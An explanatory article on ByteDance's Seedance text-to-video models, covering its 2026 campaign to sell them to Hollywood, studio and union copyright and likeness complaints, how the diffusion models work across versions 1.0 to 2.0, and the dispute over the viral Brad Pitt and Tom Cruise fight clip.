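# ByteDance's campaign to sell the Seedance video generator to Hollywood

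## Seedance, its maker and the Hollywood bodies it deals with

Seedance is a family of text-to-video AI models, which generate video clips from written descriptions. It is made by ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok. In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported on ByteDance's attempt to sell Seedance to the American film business, in an article syndicated in the Miami Herald as *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*. ByteDance was courting people ranging from independent filmmakers, some of whom work alone, to executives. The attraction was a low price and footage that looks like cinema. The newspaper cited Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks the cost and performance of AI models, which found that a minute of Seedance video with sound cost $9, against $24 for Google's Veo. It also cited filmmakers and consultants who thought Seedance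 led the market on looks. A few months earlier, a 15-second Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise had caused an uproar, and the studios' trade association had demanded that ByteDance halt its "infringing activity". ByteDance declined to comment on its American expansion.

ByteDance's effort to sell Seedance to Hollywood appears to have been open and persistent, with some private dealing. The company began hiring for 100 jobs, threw a caviar party at Cannes and hosted panels at an Amazon event near Los Angeles. It also held private conversations about financing AI films and would not discuss its plans with the press. The newspaper wrote that ByteDance had "quietly continued to court" filmmakers, which is right about the courting but at best half right about the quiet. Much of the quiet was on the customers' side. Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons*,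 told the newspaper that many studios had not approved Seedance but were letting people use it anyway. "Aggressive" would suit the timing of ByteDance's campaign and perhaps its prices, though nobody in the article describes the company putting pressure on a buyer.

### ByteDance and the parts that sell Seedance

A filmmaker who uses Seedance may deal with any of several parts of ByteDance. The research team, called Seed, builds the models and announces them. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) is its launch post for version 2.5. Volcano Engine, also spelled Volcengine, is the cloud-computing arm that sells the models to businesses in China, and BytePlus sells them abroad. Both mainly offer an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive clips, usually for a charge per use. A small production company can therefore use Seedance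 every day through another company's website without ever opening a ByteDance product.

ByteDance also puts the model into its own apps. In China these are Doubao, a chatbot, and Jimeng, an app for making images and video. Dreamina is Jimeng's counterpart for users abroad, and CapCut is a video editor popular outside China. In August 2026 ByteDance was running a closed test of Seedance Studio. According to *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), Seedance Studio is meant to take a user from the first plan through generating and revising material to a finished film, whereas the earlier apps produced clips of a few seconds.

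What a customer can make with Seedance can depend on the software they use to access it. After the studios complained, ByteDance added safeguards to CapCut. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that it was unclear whether those safeguards also covered clips generated through other companies' software.

Seedance made its name commercially outside Hollywood. Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 24)* (2026) describes version 2.0 as the dominant production tool in China's micro-drama industry, which makes serials in very short episodes, mostly for phones. 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* reports that a week after the release, queues ran to more than ten hours a day. It also mentions a rumour that Seedance had become ByteDance's first AI business to make real money. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, replied that the revenue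 was not that high. When Volcano Engine announced version 2.5 on 23 June 2026, it named professional filmmaking and commercial advertising as its target markets.

钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported that by September Seedance was starting to cut prices as China's AI micro-drama market peaked, after a first half of the year in which its salespeople had hardly needed to sell. ByteDance was already courting American filmmakers in the spring, when Chinese demand was at its strongest, so the Hollywood campaign was probably not a search for replacement customers.

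Press accounts disagree about ByteDance's relation to TikTok. The Los Angeles Times calls ByteDance the "former majority owner", TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* calls it the "former parent", and Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* (2026) still calls it the parent company. "Former majority owner" is accurate for the United States, where a joint venture took over the app in January 2026 and ByteDance kept a minority stake in the venture. ByteDance still owns TikTok elsewhere. The deal did not include Seedance, so an American studio that licenses the model is doing business with ByteDance itself.

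### The buyers and the bodies that speak for Hollywood

"Hollywood" here includes at least two kinds of customer, with different reasons to hesitate. A major studio such as Disney or Paramount has money, but it also owns famous characters, which many Seedance users like to imitate. Before the studio uses any tool on a film, its lawyers must be satisfied that the tool won't give someone else a claim on the finished picture, and that scripts and unreleased footage will be safe on the supplier's computers. Lower video prices do little to address either concern.

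Independent filmmakers mainly lack money, so price can decide whether they make a film at all. Rupert Wainwright, who met Seedance executives in May, wants to make a "hybrid AI film" about a Christian saint in third-century Rome, shooting part of it on location in Europe and generating the rest. Independents can still face the clearance problem later, however. Kavan Cardoza, who makes a fantasy series for YouTube with Seedance, told the Los Angeles Times that he hopes a major studio will eventually turn it into a film. That studio's lawyers would then want to know how he had made the series.

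The two groups are less distinct in practice if Kuwahara is right that studios tolerate the use of Seedance. He named no studio, and tolerating a tool is very different from licensing it. Jason Zada, a director who is making a horror film with Seedance, said that ByteDance had been quoting some major studios $2 million for unrestricted special access. He was not describing a deal of his own, so the figure is best treated as industry talk until a studio or ByteDance confirms it.

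An Agence France-Presse report of 22 July, The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), describes Hollywood forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology increasingly openly. Studios can choose among American suppliers, including Google and the start-ups Runway and Luma, and Seedance also has Chinese rivals in Kling and Alibaba's HappyHorse. OpenAI, another large American competitor, announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue its Sora video app and the API. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Sora had about 1 million daily users at launch and under 500,000 later.

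The Motion Picture Association (MPA) is the trade association of the major film studios and streaming companies. It lobbies governments, pursues piracy and runs the American film-rating system. On 20 February 2026 it sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop an alleged violation. Such letters often come before a lawsuit, but they are not court orders. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the MPA had never sent one to a major AI firm before. The MPA does not own its members' films, and each studio can act for itself, as Disney did when it sent its own letter a week earlier.

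SAG-AFTRA is the union of American film, television and radio performers. Most of its dealings with the studios are negotiations over pay and working conditions, but in the dispute with ByteDance it unusually took their side. Both complained that Seedance 2.0 "blatantly" violated copyright and used the likenesses of actors and others without permission, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*.

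However, the two bodies want different things. A studio might be content if ByteDance paid to license its characters, but that would not help an actor who lost work to generated performers. The union objected that the technology "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood", according to TechRadar. The union has also condemned AI-generated actors such as Tilly Norwood. Cardoza told the Los Angeles Times that he could not afford Brad Pitt and expected to be able to generate an actor just as good in the future.

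### Some terms

A prompt is the written instruction a user gives the model. The prompt for the Pitt and Cruise clip was only two lines long, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*.

Faces are hard to describe in words, so filmmakers usually add references, which are images, video clips or sound files whose characters, motion, style or voice the output should copy. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once. Cardoza used references to keep each character consistent between shots, which he said had been a persistent problem before. He photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered brown jacket, used the photographs to make a stylised character, and then gave the pictures of that character back to Seedance. He repeated this for each member of the cast.

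A take is one clip from one run of the model. As on a film set, some takes are unusable, so the filmmaker runs the model again. Zada sees this as an advantage because he can regenerate a scene as often as he likes and rewrite the script around the day's results. But rejected takes still cost money, so a minute of finished film costs more than a minute of generated video unless every take is usable.

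Likeness means a person's recognisable face, body or voice, which the law protects separately from copyright. Copyright covers works such as films, scripts and drawn characters. In Hollywood a studio usually owns the copyright, while a likeness belongs to the person. A generated clip of Tom Cruise in a street fight raises a question of likeness even if it copies no film, while a clip of a cartoon character raises one of copyright. A generated scene with a *Star Trek* captain could easily raise both. The works used to train the model raise a further copyright question. According to an Axios report quoted by Currier (2026), Disney alleged in its letter that ByteDance had used Disney's works to train and develop Seedance without paying for them.

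Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a model from producing certain output, such as protected characters or real people. A filter might reject a prompt that contains a star's name, refuse a photograph of a real face as a reference, or check the finished clip before the user sees it. Axios' *Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom* (2026) reports that Chinese models ship with fewer guardrails, especially for copyrighted material and likenesses. Guardrails don't address a complaint like Disney's over training, because even a model with perfect filters would have learned from the same films.

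### Main events, June 2025 to December 2026

- June 2025: ByteDance releases the first Seedance model.
- 11 February 2026: An Irish filmmaker makes the Pitt and Cruise clip, a day before the date that Axios gives for the launch of Seedance 2.0.
- 13 February 2026: Disney sends ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter.
- 16 February 2026: ByteDance promises stronger safeguards.
- 20 February 2026: The MPA sends a letter of its own.
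- Spring 2026: ByteDance introduces Seedance in the United States at a Santa Monica event, having earlier put the global launch of 2.0 on hold, as Osawa and Liu, in *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood*, reported.
- May 2026: Films made with Seedance screen in and around the Cannes festival, while ByteDance steps up its efforts to make money from the model, as described by Chang, in *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes as TikTok owner challenges Hollywood norms*.
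- July 2026: The Los Angeles Times reports on the Hollywood campaign.
- 31 July 2026: ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5, which generates clips of up to 30 seconds.
- August 2026: The MPA and ByteDance sign a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do, covering Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to the Russian film site Фильм Про's *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза*.
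- 22 October 2026: Twenty studios and directors get trial access to output in 4K, a resolution with four times the pixels of the earlier 1080p limit; EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reports about 20 works in trials.
- 16 November 2026: ByteDance opens the 4K version to API customers generally, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a Chinese trade column with a promotional tone.

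## How Seedance generates video, from version 1.0 to 2.0

Seedance is a diffusion model. It makes a clip by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. ByteDance Seed's technical report *Seedance 1.0* (June 2025) describes the process most fully. Version 2.0, which ByteDance took to Hollywood, probably works on the same principles, but ByteDance has published much less about it.

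### Compressing the video

Even a short video contains a huge quantity of numbers, three for every pixel in every frame, so Seedance works on a compressed version. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, has an encoder that turns pixels into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. In version 1.0 the encoder shrinks time by a factor of 4 and height and width by 16 each, but it keeps 48 numbers at each position in the grid where a pixel has three. The compression ratio is therefore

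$$r = \frac{48}{3 \times 4 \times 16 \times 16} = \frac{1}{64}$$

A five-second clip of 121 frames at 864 by 480 pixels holds about 150 million numbers. Its latent holds about 2.4 million, in 31 time steps with a grid of 30 by 54 positions at each. (The saving is slightly less than 64-fold because the first frame gets a time step to itself. This also lets the encoder treat a still image as a video of one frame.)

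The decoder can't restore detail that the encoder has discarded, so the autoencoder limits how real the finished picture can look. *Seaweed-7B* (2025), ByteDance's report on an earlier research model, compared an autoencoder that did all the compression itself with one that compressed less and left the next network to shrink its output further. With the same amount of computing, the first design trained faster and ended up better. Seedance 1.0 uses the same compression settings as that design.

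### Adding noise and learning to remove it

To train the model, ByteDance takes the latent of a real clip, mixes it with random noise and has a second network predict the way back. *Seedance 1.0* states the training objective only in words, as flow matching with velocity prediction. The report on ByteDance's image generator, *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), gives this kind of objective in symbols. Let $x_0$ be the clean latent, $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture is

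$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clip and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, the mixture moves along a straight line, and its velocity (the rate at which it changes as $t$ rises) is $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a set of conditions $C$, such as the clip's caption, and predicts the velocity. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error:

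$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t; C) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2$$

Seedream 3.0's training loss has a second term that speeds up training by pulling the network's internal features towards those of an existing vision model. ByteDance mentions no such term for Seedance.

Suppose a latent had only two numbers. The clean clip is (0.8, −0.4) and the noise is (−0.2, 1.0), so the true velocity is (−1.0, 1.4). At $t=0.5$ the mixture is (0.3, 0.3). If the network predicts (−0.9, 1.2), it is off by 0.1 and 0.2, and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Training changes the parameters slightly to reduce this error, then repeats with other clips, noise and values of $t$.

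To generate a clip, the model runs the other way, from $t=1$ towards $t=0$, with no real clip to start from. Say it has reached $t=0.75$ with the values (0.05, 0.65), and the network predicts a velocity of (−1.0, 1.4). A step of 0.25 subtracts a quarter of the velocity:

$$(0.05,\ 0.65) - 0.25 \times (-1.0,\ 1.4) = (0.30,\ 0.30)$$

Two more such steps lead to (0.8, −0.4), which the decoder would turn into pixels. In a real run, the latent has millions of numbers, and the predicted velocity changes from step to step.

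Even though the path is straight, the model needs more than one step because many different clips fit the same prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper whose design Seedance 1.0 follows, points out that the best prediction from pure noise aims at the average of the data. If half the suitable clips have 0.8 in some position and half have −0.8, a single step lands on 0, which matches neither. With smaller steps, the mixture can drift towards one clip or the other, depending on the noise it started from, so a filmmaker who runs the same prompt twice with fresh noise gets two different takes.

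Predictions are hardest at middle values of $t$, where the mixture is part clip and part noise. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training recipes on two image datasets. The recipe with the best average rank, 1.54, drew $t$ from a logit-normal distribution, which favours middle values. The same method with $t$ spread evenly had an average rank of 5.67. ByteDance adopted logit-normal sampling for Seedance 1.0 and shifted the values towards more noise for longer or higher-resolution videos. Such videos repeat a lot of information between neighbouring pixels and frames, so it takes more noise to hide the picture.

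### Several shots from one prompt in version 1.0

The network that predicts the velocity is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It treats each position in the latent as a token and uses attention, an operation in which tokens draw information from one another. The five-second clip above has 50,220 tokens, so letting each attend to every other would mean about 2.5 billion pairs in each layer. In version 1.0, some layers instead compare tokens only within a frame, which cuts the number of pairs 31-fold, and others compare tokens in small regions across all the frames. Only the within-frame layers take in the caption.

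This saves money but may reduce quality. In *Seaweed-7B*, ByteDance found that full attention beat a restricted form when training ran long enough. But when ByteDance compared full attention with a design that alternated it with within-frame layers, human raters found full attention only marginally better for videos made from text.

Version 1.0's main novelty for storytelling was its ability to produce several shots with the same subject from one prompt. ByteDance trained it on clips of up to 12 seconds, some of which contained cuts, and captioned each shot separately. The model's position codes place the shots and their captions in order. A prompt might ask for a woman crying outside a bar, then the cigarette ends at her feet, then a man putting a hand on her shoulder. The model denoises all three shots together, and attention across frames lets information about the woman pass between them.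 Attention doesn't extend from one run to the next, which is a problem when a scene needs more than one clip.

The base model produces 480p video. A second diffusion model, the refiner, enlarges it to 720p or 1080p and adds fine detail, using the smaller video as a guide. Version 1.0 can also start from a picture, which it receives as a clean first frame next to the noisy ones. A mask of ones and zeros marks which frames are given.

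### Captions, human preferences and speed

A video model can follow an instruction about a camera move only if its training captions described camera moves. So ByteDance had people write detailed descriptions of sample clips in Chinese and English, covering what changes (actions, camera movement) and what stays the same (appearance, style, setting). It trained a captioning model on these descriptions and used that model to caption the rest of the data. Because ordinary users don't write such detailed captions, a language model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B first rewrites the user's prompt in the same style, and the video model may receive far more detail than the user typed. The rewriter sometimes changed the prompt's meaning, so ByteDance trained it further on pairs of faithful and unfaithful rewrites.

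After the main training, ByteDance fine-tuned the video model on hand-picked clips with manually checked captions, covering several hundred categories of style and motion. It trained separate models on different subsets and merged them. *Seaweed-7B* reports that too much fine-tuning of this kind improved the footage's colour but made the model worse at following prompts and at motion.

ByteDance next trained the model on human preferences. Annotators looked at several clips and picked the best and the worst on one quality, such as motion, provided that the best clip was no worse than the other in other respects. ByteDance used these choices to train three reward models, networks that score a clip roughly as the annotators would. The first scores the basics, including whether the clip matches the text and whether bodies hold their shape, the second scores motion, and the third scores the look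 of key frames. ByteDance then adjusted the video model to raise the combined score, and repeated the cycle over several rounds. *Seedance 1.0* reports that this worked better than three standard alternatives, but gives no scores for the comparison. Such training could favour footage that impresses people at first sight, which is useful in a sales demonstration.

Finally, ByteDance made the model faster. Each denoising step requires a full pass through a large network, so ByteDance used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reach the original model's result in fewer steps. One method divides the path from noise to clip into segments and trains the student to cross each in larger steps. Another trains the student to match the original's noise predictions. A third trains the student against a network that learns to detect inferior output, which counters the blur that large steps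 cause. The loss in quality can be small. *Seaweed-7B* reports that a version of its model with only 8 network passes had a win rate of 56% in one evaluation, against 58% for the original.

ByteDance also slimmed down the decoder, which doubled the decoder's speed, and used lower-precision arithmetic. The company says its changes together made generation more than ten times faster. By its own measurement, version 1.0 could make a five-second clip at 1080p in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20, a data-centre chip. Speed matters commercially because computing time is a large part of the cost of a take. ByteDance gives no comparable time for version 2.0, saying only that a variant called Seedance 2.0 Fast is quicker.

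### Picture and sound together in version 1.5 pro

Version 1.0 made silent video. Version 1.5 pro, which Vercel's *Seedance v1.5 Pro* dates to 16 December 2025, generates speech, sound effects and background sound along with the picture. A filmmaker could instead add sound to a silent clip with another model, but the picture would already be fixed, so if a character's lips didn't match the line, the filmmaker would have to change the sound to fit.

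The formula for adding noise also works for sound. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes an audio generator that uses the same straight-line mixture and velocity target, but with compressed sound instead of compressed video. A joint model can therefore denoise both at once, and the difficulty is keeping them synchronized.

ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes two branches, one for video and one for audio, with a "cross-modal joint module" between them. It does not explain how the module works, but published designs for similar models give a good idea of what it may do. According to *OmniVAE* (2026), the open models Ovi, LTX-2 and MOVA all connect a video network to an audio network through attention in both directions. In *LTX-2* (2026), the video branch has 14 billion parameters and the audio branch has 5 billion. The two branches exchange information in every block, so the image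 of a closing door and the sound of its bang can influence each other while both are still being generated.

The branches also need a common clock. Video latents are coarse in time and audio latents are fine. In *SkyReels-V4* (2026), five seconds take up 21 time steps of video but 218 of audio. If the model simply matched the numbers, step 10 of the video, about 2.4 seconds in, would line up with step 10 of the audio, about 0.2 seconds in. The door would close two seconds after the bang. *MOVA* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to multiply each video position by the ratio of the two rates:

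$$s = \frac{f_a}{f_v} = \frac{218}{21} \approx 10.4$$

Video step 10 then corresponds to audio step 104, 2.4 seconds in. *ALIVE* (2026) uses a similar correction and also rescales the signals passing between the branches, because audio and video latents have different value ranges. Any of these could resemble ByteDance's module, but there is no way to check.

ByteDance is more open about the training material for 1.5 pro. It favoured clips whose sound matched the picture, captioned the sound as well as the image, and included audio quality in the preference training. Its evaluators checked for speech without lip movement and for the wrong number of moving mouths. The report on version 2.0 still lists lip-sync errors in dialogue scenes with several speakers among the model's faults.

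### Version 2.0 and the use of references

Version 2.0 came out in China in early February 2026. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a model that generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p and accepts up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips as references alongside text. Longer clips and 4K output are features of version 2.5, though some web pages wrongly attribute 20-second clips or 4K to version 2.0.

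| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 pro | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Sound | None | Generated with the picture | Generated with the picture, in two channels |
| Input besides text | An image | First and last frame, on one reseller's site | Up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips |
| Clip length | 5 seconds in ByteDance's speed test | 4 to 12 seconds, on the same site | 4 to 15 seconds |
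| Resolution | Up to 1080p, with the refiner | 1080p, according to Vercel | 480p or 720p |

The reseller's entries for 1.5 pro come from *Seedance 1.5 Pro added to Content Generator*, an update notice on the image-generation site getimg. The listed resolution is lower for 2.0 than for 1.5 pro. The larger change for a filmmaker is in the inputs a user can supply.

Suppose a director wants three shots of a lighthouse keeper: climbing the stairs with a lantern, lighting the lamp in close-up, and standing on the rocks the next morning. The keeper is a woman in her sixties with a grey plait and a yellow coat with a torn left pocket. The shots need different locations and light, so the director generates them as separate clips. With text prompts alone, each clip starts from new noise and can show any woman who fits the description. The director is likely to get three different women in different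 yellow coats, and the tear may move to the other pocket.

The older method, supplying a first frame, helps only partly because it fixes the shot's opening picture, including the background and camera angle. The director would need a new still of the keeper for every location, and each still would have to show the same woman. Using the last frame of one shot as the first frame of the next is no better. If she ends a shot at the top of the stairs with her back to the camera, the model has no face to copy for the close-up.

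With version 2.0, the director can prepare four images once: the keeper's face from the front, her face in profile, the whole costume, and the torn pocket. The director uploads the same four for each shot and changes only the prompt. The setting can then change from the stairs to the lamp room to the rocks, while the face and coat are always based on the same images. An error in the second clip does not carry over into the third, because the model generates the third from the original images rather than from the second clip. Five image slots remain for the lamp room or another character. An audio clip can supply her voice, and a video of someone climbing stairs can supply the movement.

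ByteDance does not explain how version 2.0 takes in these references. In *SkyReels-V4*, which accepts the same four kinds of input, an encoder turns text, images, video and sound into numbers that both the video and the audio branch use as they denoise. In the training formula, the references join the caption in $C$. They narrow the range of suitable clips but do not force the model to copy the keeper's face exactly.

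The results can therefore still go wrong, especially when there is more to match. *Seedance 2.0* lists consistency among several characters as a weakness. In ByteDance's own tests, the model scored only 2.37 out of 5 for resemblance when copying a face and a voice together. Some requests may also fail before the model runs, because CapCut blocks input images that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. A director could not use a photograph of an actress he had hired, though an image of an invented lighthouse keeper might be accepted.

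### Editing and extending footage

Version 2.0 can also edit a video that the user uploads, whether or not Seedance made it. The director could ask for a red coat instead of the yellow one, a different style or a new action. The director could also combine tasks, for instance by replacing the person in an existing shot with the keeper from the reference images.

Masks are a common way to do this. In *Stable Audio 3*, which generates sound, a random mask marks some parts of a training recording to keep and others to fill. The model receives the kept parts without added noise and has to generate the rest, with separate error terms for the filled and kept parts. For video, a mask can cover part of the picture for part of the time, as in *SkyReels-V4*, so the model can rebuild the coat while the staircase stays as it was. ByteDance has not disclosed whether version 2.0 edits this way. Its evaluators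 found that every model they tested sometimes failed to make a requested edit or altered parts of the picture that should have stayed the same. The second fault may be worse for a filmmaker, because a changed wall or prop can be easy to miss until the shot is placed beside the ones before and after it.

Sound is harder to repair, because no model in ByteDance's tests, including version 2.0, supported editing the audio of an existing video. A director who likes a take except for one line of dialogue would have to generate it again or fix the sound with other software. ByteDance says version 2.0 produces several audio tracks at once, covering background, effects and narration, but doesn't make clear whether users can download them separately.

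To make a scene longer than 15 seconds, a user can ask for a continuation, which is a new shot that carries on the story, or an extension, which lengthens the existing shot forwards or backwards. *Seaweed-7B* describes one way to train a model for extension, in which the model receives clean frames from the existing part, marked with a mask, and generates the others.

*Seedance 2.0* reports that extension is the model's weakest task of this kind. Only 32% of its extensions earned the top mark for following the task, against 89% for Google's Veo 3.1. The comparison is a little unfair to Seedance, which accepts any uploaded video, while Veo 3.1 can extend only videos it generated. Still, where the new footage joins the old, it has to match the position, speed and lighting of everything in the frame, and a viewer will notice if it doesn't. Continuation went better, although colours sometimes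 shifted and characters sometimes vanished or appeared twice. A director using version 2.0 would probably do better to build a long scene from separate shots with shared references than to extend one shot.

### What ByteDance leaves out

The report on version 2.0 consists of an introduction, test results and a list of contributors. It calls the architecture "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale" but does not specify the layers, compression settings, number of parameters or amount of computing used in training. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) adds only that the model generates audio and video jointly from four kinds of input. The report gives no information about the training data, including its sources, the number of clips and the filtering rules.

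The best clue to Seedance's likely scale is *Seaweed-7B*, a research model for which ByteDance did publish figures. Training its 7 billion parameters took 665,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, equivalent to about four weeks on 1,000 chips. The training set had on the order of 100 million clips averaging 8 seconds, or roughly 25 years of video. Version 2.0 may well have used more, since it also handles sound and references, but that is a guess.

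*Seedance 1.0* contains ByteDance's fullest statement about where Seedance's training videos came from. The company wrote that it prioritised "ethically and legally sourced content from diverse public and licensed repositories", but it named no repository and did not give the share that was licensed. "Public" is also ambiguous, since it could include film trailers, which anyone can watch online but studios still own.

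ByteDance gave more detail about how it cleaned the data. Software found logos, watermarks and subtitles and cropped the frames to remove them. This was technically sensible, because such marks can spoil what the model learns, and *Seaweed-7B* describes much the same procedure. Some of the source videos therefore carried somebody's mark, although a watermark alone does not show that ByteDance lacked a licence. Other filters removed pornography, explicit violence and child exploitation material. The report mentions a "compliance prescreening" of sources without explaining it, and describes no filter for copyrighted characters or famous faces. None of this confirms or refutes Disney's allegation about the training data.

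## The Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise clip of February 2026

Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated director from Dublin, posted the clip on X as ByteDance was launching Seedance 2.0. Kotaku (2026) dates the post to 10 February, but the post itself is dated 11 February, probably because of time zones. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote. Much of the alarm that followed depended on people reading that sentence as a complete account of how he had made the fight.

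### The fight and its audience

Pitt and Cruise, both in black, start at opposite ends of a battered concrete structure in a city. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) calls it a crumbling rooftop, Corbelle Fraga's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt* calls it a bridge, and the entertainment site mxdwn calls it a balcony. They run at each other, punch and duck, and Cruise ends the fight with a roundhouse kick. The camera sweeps around them and the clip cuts between several angles, with sound effects and music.

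Robinson also posted variations. In one, the two stars argue about the death of Jeffrey Epstein as they fight. In others, they fight a robot, or Pitt faces a "zombie ninja" with a sword. Press reports sometimes confuse the versions. The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) attributes the two-line prompt to the version with dialogue, although Robinson's remark about the prompt accompanied the one without it. He told the newspaper that he had made the clip "as a dumb joke", but he also said that many people in the business had had their heads in the sand. He asked why a Marvel film should spend seven months simulating a tidal wave if a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes.

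The post had 1.3 million views within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK. Picsart, an image-editing software company, later put the total at 1.8 million views and 9,000 likes. If both figures are right, more than 70% of the views came in the first two days. Deseret News already reported "millions of views" on 13 February, more than the post itself had, though copies elsewhere may account for the difference. These are modest numbers for a viral video, but who saw it mattered more. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* reports that the clip took off when a well-known screenwriter reposted it.

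### Reactions from people in film

That screenwriter was Rhett Reese, who wrote the *Deadpool* films. He commented, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." In later posts he predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood release, and he thought the film would be tremendous if that person had Christopher Nolan's talent. He said the clip scared him because it looked so professional, and he told The New York Times that he could see it "costing jobs all over the place". He also worried about his own job, since an AI system would write a screenplay more cheaply than he would. The clip shows 15 seconds of punching and has little to do with screenwriting, so Reese was extrapolating a long way on that point.

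Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, told the same newspaper that she hadn't seen "anything good yet", though Seedance clips of anime, science fiction and superhero battles had filled her social media accounts that week. She called such services "averaging machines" at best and wasn't worried about her job.

No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* took a position between the two. The article, written for working filmmakers, found the lighting and movement startlingly close to an expensive action film's. But it thought the editing was too busy and the setting suspiciously easy, with two men in black on a dull roof. It expected the illusion to fail with more natural costumes and recognisable landmarks, and wanted to see a story that held up for five minutes, which was a fair demand because the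 model was limited to such short clips.

Pitt has since spoken about AI in general, though apparently not about the clip. In a September 2026 *Esquire* interview quoted in GeekTyrant's *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Save Mid-Budget Movies*, he said he thought AI could reproduce one of his performances, depending on who was directing it, but that the result "might not be my choices". He also hoped AI would help films with budgets of $40 million to $90 million get made.

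### Aron Peterson's evidence

On 18 February, Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, challenged Robinson's account on his website, Shokunin Studio. He thought Robinson had used an ordinary video-to-video process, in which someone films two stuntmen and the model replaces their faces and surroundings.

Peterson's main evidence was footage of performers in front of a green screen, which software can replace with another background. He wrote that it took him only 10 seconds to find the footage on "Seedance's website", where it was the source for a different demonstration, an anime-style fight. According to Peterson, the two stuntmen in the footage perform the same choreography as Pitt and Cruise. He posted the two videos side by side on YouTube.

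Redmond (2026) quotes Peterson's other reasons at length in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*. Peterson argued that AI generators are bad at realistic camera movement, especially handheld shake, and that a short prompt was very unlikely to produce a whole fight from several angles. He also noticed that some of the punches miss. Stunt performers miss on purpose to avoid hurting each other, which generated fighters don't need to do.

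The missed punches are weak evidence that the model didn't generate the whole fight. The website No Film School noticed them too and still assumed that the model had generated everything. A video model learns what a fight looks like from its training footage. If that footage includes films, it includes many punches that stunt performers pulled, so a model that imitates screen fights well should sometimes generate punches that miss.

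The argument from camera movement is also weak, because it rests largely on what earlier generators could do. Peterson acknowledged that Seedance 2.0 was newer and more reliable, but still concluded that somebody had generated a separate clip for every angle and joined them. However, Seedance can put several shots in one clip. Robinson's clip also lasts exactly 15 seconds, the limit for version 2.0. That is consistent with a single run, though an editor could have cut separate clips to the same length.

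The matching choreography is much harder to explain away, because two unrelated fights would hardly share a whole sequence of moves in the same order. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video* found the side-by-side comparison convincing. But The A.V. Club couldn't find the green-screen footage on Seedance's website, where the links to further examples led to error pages, so the only evidence of the footage's origin is Peterson's word. It is also unclear which site "Seedance's website" refers to, since many sites offer the model.

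Even a perfect match would not show which video came first. Somebody could have uploaded Robinson's clip to Seedance 2.0 and asked for two stuntmen in front of a green screen. Peterson published a week after the clip appeared, which was plenty of time to do this. Neither Kotaku nor The A.V. Club gives a date for the green-screen footage. If it existed before 10 February, this explanation is wrong and Peterson's becomes by far the most likely.

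Several writers were more certain. Kotaku wrote that the apparent leap in technology was "probably still snake oil", and the television writer David Slack called it a con. Redmond accused Seedance of faking its results. All of them relied on Peterson, so their agreement adds no new evidence.

Robinson doesn't appear to have answered Peterson in public. The Times, which interviewed Robinson in March, still described a two-line prompt and a result minutes later, and did not mention uploaded files. ByteDance doesn't seem to have addressed the point either. Its mid-February statement, as Ortutay reported it, came before Peterson's post and dealt only with safeguards.

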